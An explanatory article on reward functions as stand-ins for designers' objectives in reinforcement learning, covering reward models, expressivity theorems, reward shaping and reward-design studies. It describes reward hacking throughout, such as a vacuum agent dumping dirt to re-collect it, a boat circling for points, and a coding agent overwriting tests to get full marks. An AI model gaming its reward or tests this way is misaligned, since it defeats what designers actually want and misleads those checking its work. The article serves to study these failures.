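# Reward functions as stand-ins for what designers want in reinforcement learning

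## What is a reward function, and what does it stand in for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions. After each action the agent gets a number, the reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. A reward function is the rule that calculates the reward. People write that rule, or train a model to supply it, because they want something done, such as keeping a room warm or producing software that runs without errors. What they want, the intended objective, seldom exists in a form that a computer can evaluate, so the reward function stands in for it.

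The quality of that stand-in once mattered mostly to people who built game-playing programs and robots, but it now affects much of the work behind large language models. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a December lecture, shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into a usable assistant and consists largely of reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. Lambert puts the number of training environments for agents at about a million, each of which needs a rule for assigning reward.

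### The loop of state, action and reward

The standard account comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook (2018). At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward and a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects what comes next.

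*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room temperature, and the two actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At the start of training, the heater goes on and off at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds, the thermostat settles on a sensible rule, such as switching the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, is called a policy. Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

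What the agent learns to maximise is a total. Many tasks break into episodes, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. (Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising such a sum, on average, can capture everything people mean by goals.) Designers often discount later rewards by a factor gamma between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

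Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it can also change which behaviour earns the highest return. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets +1 for leaving a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement because every escape brings a return of exactly 1, however long it takes. With gamma at 0.9, an escape on step 5 is worth about 0.66 and an escape on step 20 about 0.14, so the robot gains by leaving sooner. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze would also favour faster escapes.

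Reward measures performance at one moment and value measures it over the long run, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it in nearly those words. The value function gives the return to expect from each state onward under a particular policy. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that wanders at random on a grid of 25 squares. Leaving one square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8 because the agent then lands near the edge, where each bump gives a reward of −1. Another square gives a reward of 5 and has a value of 5.3. In practice, agents don't know these values and learn estimates from experience, by methods such as temporal-difference learning, and "value function" usually means the learned estimate. A utility function differs from both reward and value because, in decision theory, it describes what an agent prefers, as the introductory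 text *AI Safety 101* points out. A trained agent's preferences are not guaranteed to match its reward.

### Where the number comes from

The oldest method is for the designer to write the reward in code. For example, a walking robot gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Anyone can read such a rule and check what it rewards, but the task has to offer something to measure, as games do. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that tasks like answering emails or running a business don't come with a score, and that the objective of such a task is available only indirectly, through the intentions of the person who wants it done.

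They proposed learning the reward function from that person. A reward model is a neural network trained on human (or, nowadays, AI) judgements to output a reward. Usually, a person sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. The network learns to predict these choices, and its score for each piece becomes the reward. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, on 33,000 prompts. The loop is also shorter when the agent is a language model. The state is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the agent receives the reward once, so an episode usually lasts a single step and needs no discounting.

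The rule inside a reward model is whatever function the network fitted to the judgements, rather than one that someone wrote down. It gives a number to every response, including kinds that no judge ever saw.

For mathematics and programming, a program can supply the reward more cheaply by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When there is no checkable answer, as in creative writing, designers can write a rubric for each prompt and have another language model judge the response against it, as Wolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. A "grader" here means whatever computes a language model's reward, whether a test suite, an answer checker, a reward model or a judge. A test suite is as hard-coded as the thermostat's rule. It is exact about what it checks but scores nothing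 else about the program. A judge model can assess qualities that nobody knows how to code, but the reward then depends on another network's learned judgement.

One training run can mix these sources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent whose reward might come from the number of unit tests its code passes, human ratings, a "constitution" of written principles, or all three.

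### From objective to reward, and from reward to behaviour

R denotes the intended objective, treated as a function, and R-hat denotes the reward function that the agent trains on. R-hat is a proxy reward when regarded as a substitute for R. Marklund and colleagues build their model on the same pair. They argue that the designer's true preferences are too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. Two separate steps must then succeed: the designer must turn the objective into a reward function, and learning must turn the reward function into behaviour.

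*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) works through a driving task, starting with ordinary wishes such as "drive smoothly" and "drive safely". The designer keeps asking why each wish matters until the answers reach something fundamental, in this case less passenger discomfort and fewer collisions. The reward function uses stand-ins for both. Discomfort can't be measured directly, so a passenger satisfaction score replaces it. Peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) replaces collisions. The designer then drops redundant measures and takes a weighted sum of the rest. Shi and Knox fit the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of hypothetical trips.

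Some of these substitutions are nearly perfect, such as using trip duration in seconds to stand in for "minimise time". Others are looser. For example, a reward that penalises high peak deceleration also penalises an emergency stop that prevents a collision, even though the stop serves the objective.

During training, the agent learns to link cues and actions with the reward that tends to follow them. For instance, it learns to link a thermostat reading of 65°F with switching the heater on. These learned correspondences continue to guide the agent in situations the reward function has never scored. The agent may learn the wrong correspondences even when the reward function is faultless.

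In *Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes two kinds of failure. In the first, the reward function rewards something the programmer did not want, as when a coding agent gets full marks by overwriting the tests. In the second, an agent uses its learned value function to evaluate a plan so unlike anything in training that the value function and the reward function give it different scores. Byrnes illustrates the second with people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. The drug would trigger the brain's innate reward, but they refuse because their learned evaluation of taking it is negative. The comparison assumes that brains run something like reinforcement learning, which is a serious hypothesis in neuroscience but also a simplification.

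The whole chain fits into one expression. *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, defines the designer's problem as finding the reward function R-hat that maximises

S(L(E, R-hat), I)

where L is the learning algorithm, E the environment, and L(E, R-hat) the policy that training produces. I is the designer's instruction, and S scores how well the policy's behaviour fits it. (The paper writes plain R for the reward function.) The score falls on the trained agent's behaviour. A low score therefore does not reveal whether the reward function was wrong or the learning went astray. This is one of the advantages that Leike and colleagues claim for a separate reward model: people can examine what the agent is learning to achieve apart from how well it has learned to achieve it.

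### One tile and ten steps

A vacuum cleaner has been the standard example of a bad proxy for three decades. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned in a footnote that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it again. Russell and Norvig recommend instead giving the agent one point for each clean square at each time step.

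A small version of the example has one tile, which starts dirty, and an episode of 10 steps. At each step the agent can suck, dump or wait. Sucking cleans a dirty tile, dumping puts the dirt back, and waiting changes nothing. The reward is +1 each time the agent sucks up dirt. The intended objective is the number of steps that end with a clean tile. Without discounting, three policies score as follows.

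| Policy | Reward at each step | Total reward | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and wait | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Suck and dump in turn | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Idle | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Clean and wait" earns its single point on the first step and keeps the tile clean at the end of every step. "Suck and dump in turn" collects dirt on odd-numbered steps and leaves the tile dirty on even-numbered ones. It earns 5 points, the most any policy can earn, because the agent must put the dirt back before collecting it again. The reward function therefore gives the highest score to a policy that keeps the tile clean half the time. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward but ranks low under the intended objective.

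The proxy has some value because both columns rank idling last, so an agent that has just learned to suck up dirt has improved by either measure. The two measures diverge only when the agent also learns that it can dump the dirt and suck it up again.

The problem with one tile is easy to fix, but experience with larger tasks suggests that careful designers make such mistakes too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects many anecdotes of reward hacking, reports that most experienced developers expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes. It advises distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

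### The number without its meaning

The ones and zeros in the table are all that training receives from the reward function. The designer takes each 1 to mean "the floor got cleaner", but that meaning appears nowhere in the sequence. In this sense, the reward defines success for the agent only as a number to increase.

Changing only the reward can reverse what a program learns to do. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learns from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that swapping the two would make the same program get better and better at losing. The algorithm has no mechanism for detecting that losing is a strange goal.

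Words like "penalty" are also the designer's interpretation, because a reward's effect depends on how one policy's return compares with another's, not on whether the reward is negative. In the maze where the robot gets −1 per step, adding 2 to every reward makes each step's reward +1, and the best policy is then never to leave. In a discounted task that goes on forever, however, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so the choice between policies does not change.

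An agent may still know what its designer wants. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the same robot, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. They add that this boundary limits only the agent's control, so the agent may know a good deal about how its reward is computed. Language models, for example, have already learned from human text when reinforcement learning begins, and their instructions may state the objective in plain English. A model can then represent quite accurately what the designer wants, but a response that passes the tests by a trick still receives the same credit as a genuine solution with the same score.

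A trained agent does not necessarily pursue reward. In textbook theory, reward both updates the agent and is what the agent tries to obtain. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, thinks that one quantity does not play both roles in natural minds, where reward signals serve as evidence about something else. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as turntrout, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting reward. Turner strongly disagrees with the common expectation that very capable agents will be reward optimizers. An agent can collect a lot of reward during training without being one, because the pizza and the reward usually come together in training.

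## Can a reward function express everything a designer might want?

The vacuum cleaner's reward was easy to repair because a better one existed, which gives a point for every step that ends with a clean tile. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004, implies that a suitable reward exists for "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, (2021) made the bolder proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried and social intelligence to bluff about where they are. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. That could be true even if reward functions couldn't express some goals, since the squirrel needs only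 one goal that they can express. Sutton's hypothesis matters more here because a designer has a particular task in mind.

### Tasks that no reward can capture

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is an agent that learns from whatever reward she gives him. Alice may define the task in three ways:

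- as a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- as a ranking of policies, in which some may tie
- as a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty"

Abel and colleagues studied which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, and an ordering over trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function captures.

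Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that always picks the same action in the same state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action she wants in each state and 0 for the rest. A reward function can fall short when she would accept either of two policies but no mixture of them.

Suppose a robot always passes through corridor 1 and then corridor 2, and can keep left or right in each. The people who work there don't mind which side it takes as long as it takes the same side in both. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in corridor 1, and c and d the rewards for left and right in corridor 2.

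| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | Yes | a + c |
| Right, then right | Yes | b + d |
| Left, then right | No | a + d |
| Right, then left | No | b + c |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, because their total would then be higher too. A reward of 1 for keeping left, for example, gives left-left a return of 2 but right-right a return of 0, which is below both unacceptable policies. If Alice makes the two acceptable policies tie for the top score, the unacceptable ones tie with them. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies c and d by gamma in every row.

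In Abel and colleagues' version of this example, Alice wants the agent to take different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with the action labels swapped in one state. They report that no reward function can express what she wants, whatever the discount factor or the rule for moving between the states.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these shares are weak evidence about real tasks. But a Markov reward can also fail to express an ordinary instruction. In a summary with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot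 that should go all the way round a grid in either direction. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't take that into account.

### Adding memory

The standard reply is to put the missing information into the state. If "corridor 2" becomes two states, "corridor 2 after keeping left" and "corridor 2 after keeping right", a reward of 1 for staying on the same side is enough. A reward machine can do this by keeping track of relevant events and choosing the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in a two-state environment, reward machines can produce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Designers can also learn a history-dependent reward. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory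 Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, train reward models on judgements of whole trajectories so that the reward for a step can depend on earlier ones.

The corridors require little memory because the designer knows which fact to store. A designer who doesn't know may have to store the whole history, and with two choices per step there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. The agent will meet almost none of them twice. Abel and colleagues cite this growth in the number of histories as a reason to doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

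Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) go further in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that reward maximisation alone is insufficient when the state lacks the memory a task needs. An agent can sometimes make up for missing memory by acting on the world, for instance by writing itself a note. But writing the note earns no immediate reward, and standard learning rules treat the effects of missing memory as noise, so the agent may never learn that the note was useful. The argument is conceptual, and they leave most of the technical development to later work. Precup also co-wrote *Reward is enough*.

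Language models get some of this memory automatically when a grader scores complete responses. The grader can reward a response for using either British or American spelling throughout. It can't reward the same consistency across separate conversations if each reward depends on one response alone. The same arithmetic applies, with two prompts in place of the two corridors.

### The five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which goals a reward function can express. It treats a goal as preferences between histories, and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. A Markov reward function can reproduce those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

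| Axiom | What it demands | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, prefer one or be indifferent | Justice and mercy simply can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | Apple over banana, banana over chocolate, chocolate over apple |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better | Keep the average number of accidents below a limit |
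| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No gain in speed is worth any risk to life, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them but can't reverse it | Keep to the same side in both corridors |

The new axiom is what lets reward arrive one step at a time. When all five hold, the utility u of a first step t followed by a history h is

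u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The reward r(t) is the same whatever comes next. The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse which one is better. The corridor task requires that reversal, because keeping left in corridor 2 is better after going left and worse after going right.

The discount in this theorem can vary from step to step. Most systems use a single fixed gamma, which can express fewer goals. The preferences can also be the designer's rather than the agent's, in which case the histories consist of what the designer observes, which may be more than what the agent observes.

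If a goal satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth, a reward function still exists, but it must depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change in the utility of the history so far. Using the history does not help if the goal violates any of the first four axioms.

### Several aims, and attitudes to risk

Bowling and colleagues use the example of a self-driving taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. The usual approach is to combine such goals in a weighted sum, as Shi and Knox's driving reward does. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies the same way as some combination of several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards also gives that ranking. So, apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward cannot express putting safety strictly first, judging a policy by its worst score, or maximising one score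 once another has reached a minimum.

Suppose one driving style scores 10 for comfort and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 for comfort and 10 for speed, and a third scores 4 for each. Many passengers would choose the third. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the third style always gets 4 and one of the other two always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, raise this objection to Silver and colleagues, who had cited weighted combinations as evidence that one number can represent many goals.

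Memory solves the passengers' problem if the designer can score the trip as a whole, for instance by giving a reward at the end equal to the lower of the two totals. It doesn't solve problems with limits on averages. Suppose a taxi company wants as many fares as possible with an average of at most one complaint a day. Careful driving brings 20 fares and one complaint a day, and hasty driving brings 30 fares and two complaints, so the company prefers careful driving. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the taxi stays in the garage. Careful driving then averages 10 fares and half a complaint, and hasty driving averages 15 fares and one complaint. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers hasty driving. This reversal violates independence. Remembering everything that happened today doesn't help, because whether the taxi meets the limit also depends on how the day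 might have gone otherwise. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case.

Attitudes to risk are easier to handle. Skalse and Abate compare a 50% chance of $2,000,000 with a certain $900,000. The gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average, but most people would take the certain sum, because the second million adds less to their lives than the first. Economists model this with a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows. Skalse and Abate proved that, when gamma is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return of another reward across all possible trajectories. The value of the next $100 depends on how much the agent already has, which is not an input to the reward function.

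This seems to contradict Silver and colleagues, who state that a reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Both claims can be true because Silver and colleagues allow the environment, which produces the reward, to depend on the entire history. Once the state includes the running total of gains, the designer can set the reward for each gain to the amount by which it raises utility.

Vamplew and colleagues would rather give the agent several separate rewards. They argue that animals work this way, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, even where one reward can't. Two are enough for the corridors if one reward is +1 for keeping left in corridor 1 and −1 for keeping left in corridor 2, the other is its negative,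 and both totals must be at least 0. Only left-left and right-right meet that requirement. The agent then needs a learning algorithm that can handle such a requirement, rather than one that maximises a single sum. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for several objectives of this type.

### Should goals obey the axioms?

Someone who accepts the theorem can still defend Sutton's hypothesis by saying that preferences that violate the axioms are confused and so are not really goals. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Transitivity is hard to give up, but the other axioms are more open to dispute.

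*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness and independence in particular. Completeness requires that any two options be comparable, even happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Many philosophers think some values have no common scale. A reward function puts them on one anyway, so the agent trades them off at a rate the designer may never have endorsed.

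They challenge independence with a paradox due to the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the 89% of cases where both options pay the same, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, this shared part should make no difference.

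Bowling and colleagues answer that how people behave is separate from how they express their goals. That reply is reasonable if people see their Allais choices as a mistake once someone explains the paradox, but some people stand by their choices. *Three Dogmas* asks researchers to check what they give up by writing a goal as a reward function and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but it doesn't ask them to abandon reward.

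### Limits of the form and mistakes by the designer

A reward can fail because no reward function of the permitted kind fits the objective, or because one exists but the designer wrote a different one. The vacuum cleaner is an example of the second failure. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) gives another, in which a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness gets rid of every source of mess, including the pets and the children. That reward leaves out something the designer cares about, which a better reward could include. The corridors are an example of the first failure, because no choice of a, b, c and d would have worked.

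For small environments, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes an environment and a task, and either returns a reward function that captures the task or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, but it requires a complete specification of the environment and a statement of which policies or trajectories are preferred, and real designers can seldom provide either.

Whether a reward function can express some objectives depends on what the designer knows. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction "always be able to return to the start", which concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a building with a known floor plan, the designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise entering them. But no single reward function expresses the instruction in every building, because a door that opens from both sides in one may lock behind the agent in another.

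The distinction also affects what learning a reward from people can achieve. More human judgements can correct a reward model's error about how much passengers dislike sudden braking. But if the model scores each step without memory of earlier steps, no number of judgements will make it rank the corridor policies correctly. Fixing that requires changing the model's inputs or how the agent uses its scores.

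## Why do the rewards that people write differ from what they want?

Designers often knowingly choose a reward function that differs from their objective, because an exact reward would be too hard to learn from. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player wins by carrying an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but *AI Finds A Way* notes that wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also goes up for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there over and over.

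### Hints that cancel out

Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it can change the best policy, depending on the form of the added reward. Suppose a robot starts in a hall. One step takes it to a doorway, and another takes it outside, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.9. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.22 for each step from the hall to the doorway. The best policy is now to walk back and forth between the hall and the doorway forever.

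In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, which is higher for more promising states. The agent's reward for each step then includes the extra term

γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

If the potential is 0.5 in the hall, 0.8 in the doorway and 0 outside, the agent still earns an extra 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 for stepping from the hall to the doorway, but it now loses 0.35 for stepping back.

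| Path | Reward for leaving only | With the 0.22 bonus | With the potential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight out | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| Back to the hall once, then out | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.23 |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 1.16 | −0.50 |

The potential term lowers every return by exactly 0.5, the potential of the starting state. Written out over an episode, the extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

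The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, because no later step will subtract it.

The 1999 theorem has a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If a designer knows nothing about the environment or the original reward, potential-based bonuses are the only transition bonuses sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward. Attempts to get around this limit have had mixed results. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a method in 2015 for converting any Markov reward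 into a potential-based one, but others showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged can still affect how a robot learns. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, on a map with pools of lava that end the episode. If a robot steps into lava from a spot where the potential is −0.6, the potential rises to 0, so the fatal step earns an extra 0.6. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same total whether the robot dies or reaches the goal, so shaping never makes dying the best policy. But *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) points out that PPO, a widely used training algorithm, learns from single rewards and short stretches of them rather than from whole episodes. The paper predicts that shaping will increase deaths early in training, while the robot still moves almost at random.

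The most helpful potential is the value function of the best policy. The agent can then find the best long-run action by picking the one with the highest expected reward at the next step. But a designer who knew this value function would already have solved the task. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the idea only as a model of good feedback on a mathematical proof. The potential would rise with each correct step and collapse at the first error.

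### A better reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dropped the requirement that the reward must preserve the best policy. They start from a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life and plays the part of the intended objective. The optimal reward function is the one that leads a particular learner to the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

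r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history that results when the agent learns from reward r in one of the environments, and F is the fitness function. The definition does not require r* to resemble F.

In the main experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent spends 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating raises fitness by 1 and drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

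The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. It included a small penalty for thirst, which fitness ignores. Every reward function that outperformed the best one ignoring thirst had such a penalty, and the ideal size was about 0.04. With much larger incentives to drink, the agent avoided thirst but ate too rarely. Reward functions that copied fitness, giving a positive reward for eating and 0 for everything else, did very poorly.

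The thirst penalty helps because the agent's life is short. With unlimited experience, the agent's learning algorithm would find the best policy for the fitness reward even without the penalty.

In a second experiment, food was kept in boxes but appeared only after the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function still penalised opening a box less than other hungry states (−0.01 rather than −0.05). The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty and was ready to get the food when it appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play in young animals, which evolution may have made rewarding because it pays off later.

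### Tuning by trial and error

An optimal reward in this sense is optimal for one learner, so it may work badly for another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this on a version of the same food-and-water task. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. One reward function led to an average of 232,055 steps without hunger under one algorithm and 107 under another.

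Most designers tune their rewards by watching one learner. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the task. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants added hints.

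Booth and colleagues tested whether each submitted reward expressed the task by computing its best policy directly, so that poor learning could not affect the result. The share of rewards that passed was 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The best policies for the other 53% did worse at the task itself.

Many participants also discarded better rewards. Of 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 under one of these algorithms for another that scored 1,031. This is a loose test for overfitting, since one better result out of three is enough. It also covers only one small task, but a small task should be easier to get right than most.

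The most common cause was ranking the states from best to worst and giving each a number to match, which 83% of participants did. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. But the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and it can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water, whereas a trip to the food risks a run of −1s on the way back. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever and never eat. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

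### Means that become ends

Water matters in this task only because a thirsty agent can't eat. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight reward for a means can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

- a common state with a reward of 0, from which an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε
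- a means with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on to the goal
- a goal with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state

Let ε be 1% and M be 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends 100 steps on average in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer gives the means a reward of 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a good sign.

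| Policy | Designer's reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | 5 | −1 |

The agent goes to the means and stays there, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Even a reward of 1 at the means, a hundredth of the reward at the goal, would keep it there.

Marklund and colleagues describe the error as mixing up reward and value. The means has a low reward but a high value, since the goal is one step away. They consider proxy rewards of the form

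R-hat = (1 − β)R + βV

where V is the value function of the best policy and β measures how far value has leaked into reward. (Rescaling R-hat or adding a constant makes no difference.) They prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the best policy under the proxy earns −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The same hint would be harmless as a potential. If the means had a potential of 5 and the other states 0, then without discounting the agent would gain 5 on arriving, gain nothing by staying and lose 5 on leaving. The hint does harm because it rewards the agent at every step it spends in the state and subtracts nothing afterwards.

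Such a reward can also be learned from people's preferences. When people compare two clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent in a better position, but the usual training method assumes that they judge only what happened within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. They point to a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

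The theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state example. For richer environments, Marklund and colleagues give two warning signs but no proof: the agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can linger in states that have high value but low reward. An AI therapist might fit this description. If it received a reward each time a patient resisted a compulsion for a minute, curing the patient would end those rewards. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that chess is easier because the designer can tell means from ends. The player protects the queen only to win, so the reward can depend on the result alone.

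### The boat that never finished

The best-known case of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

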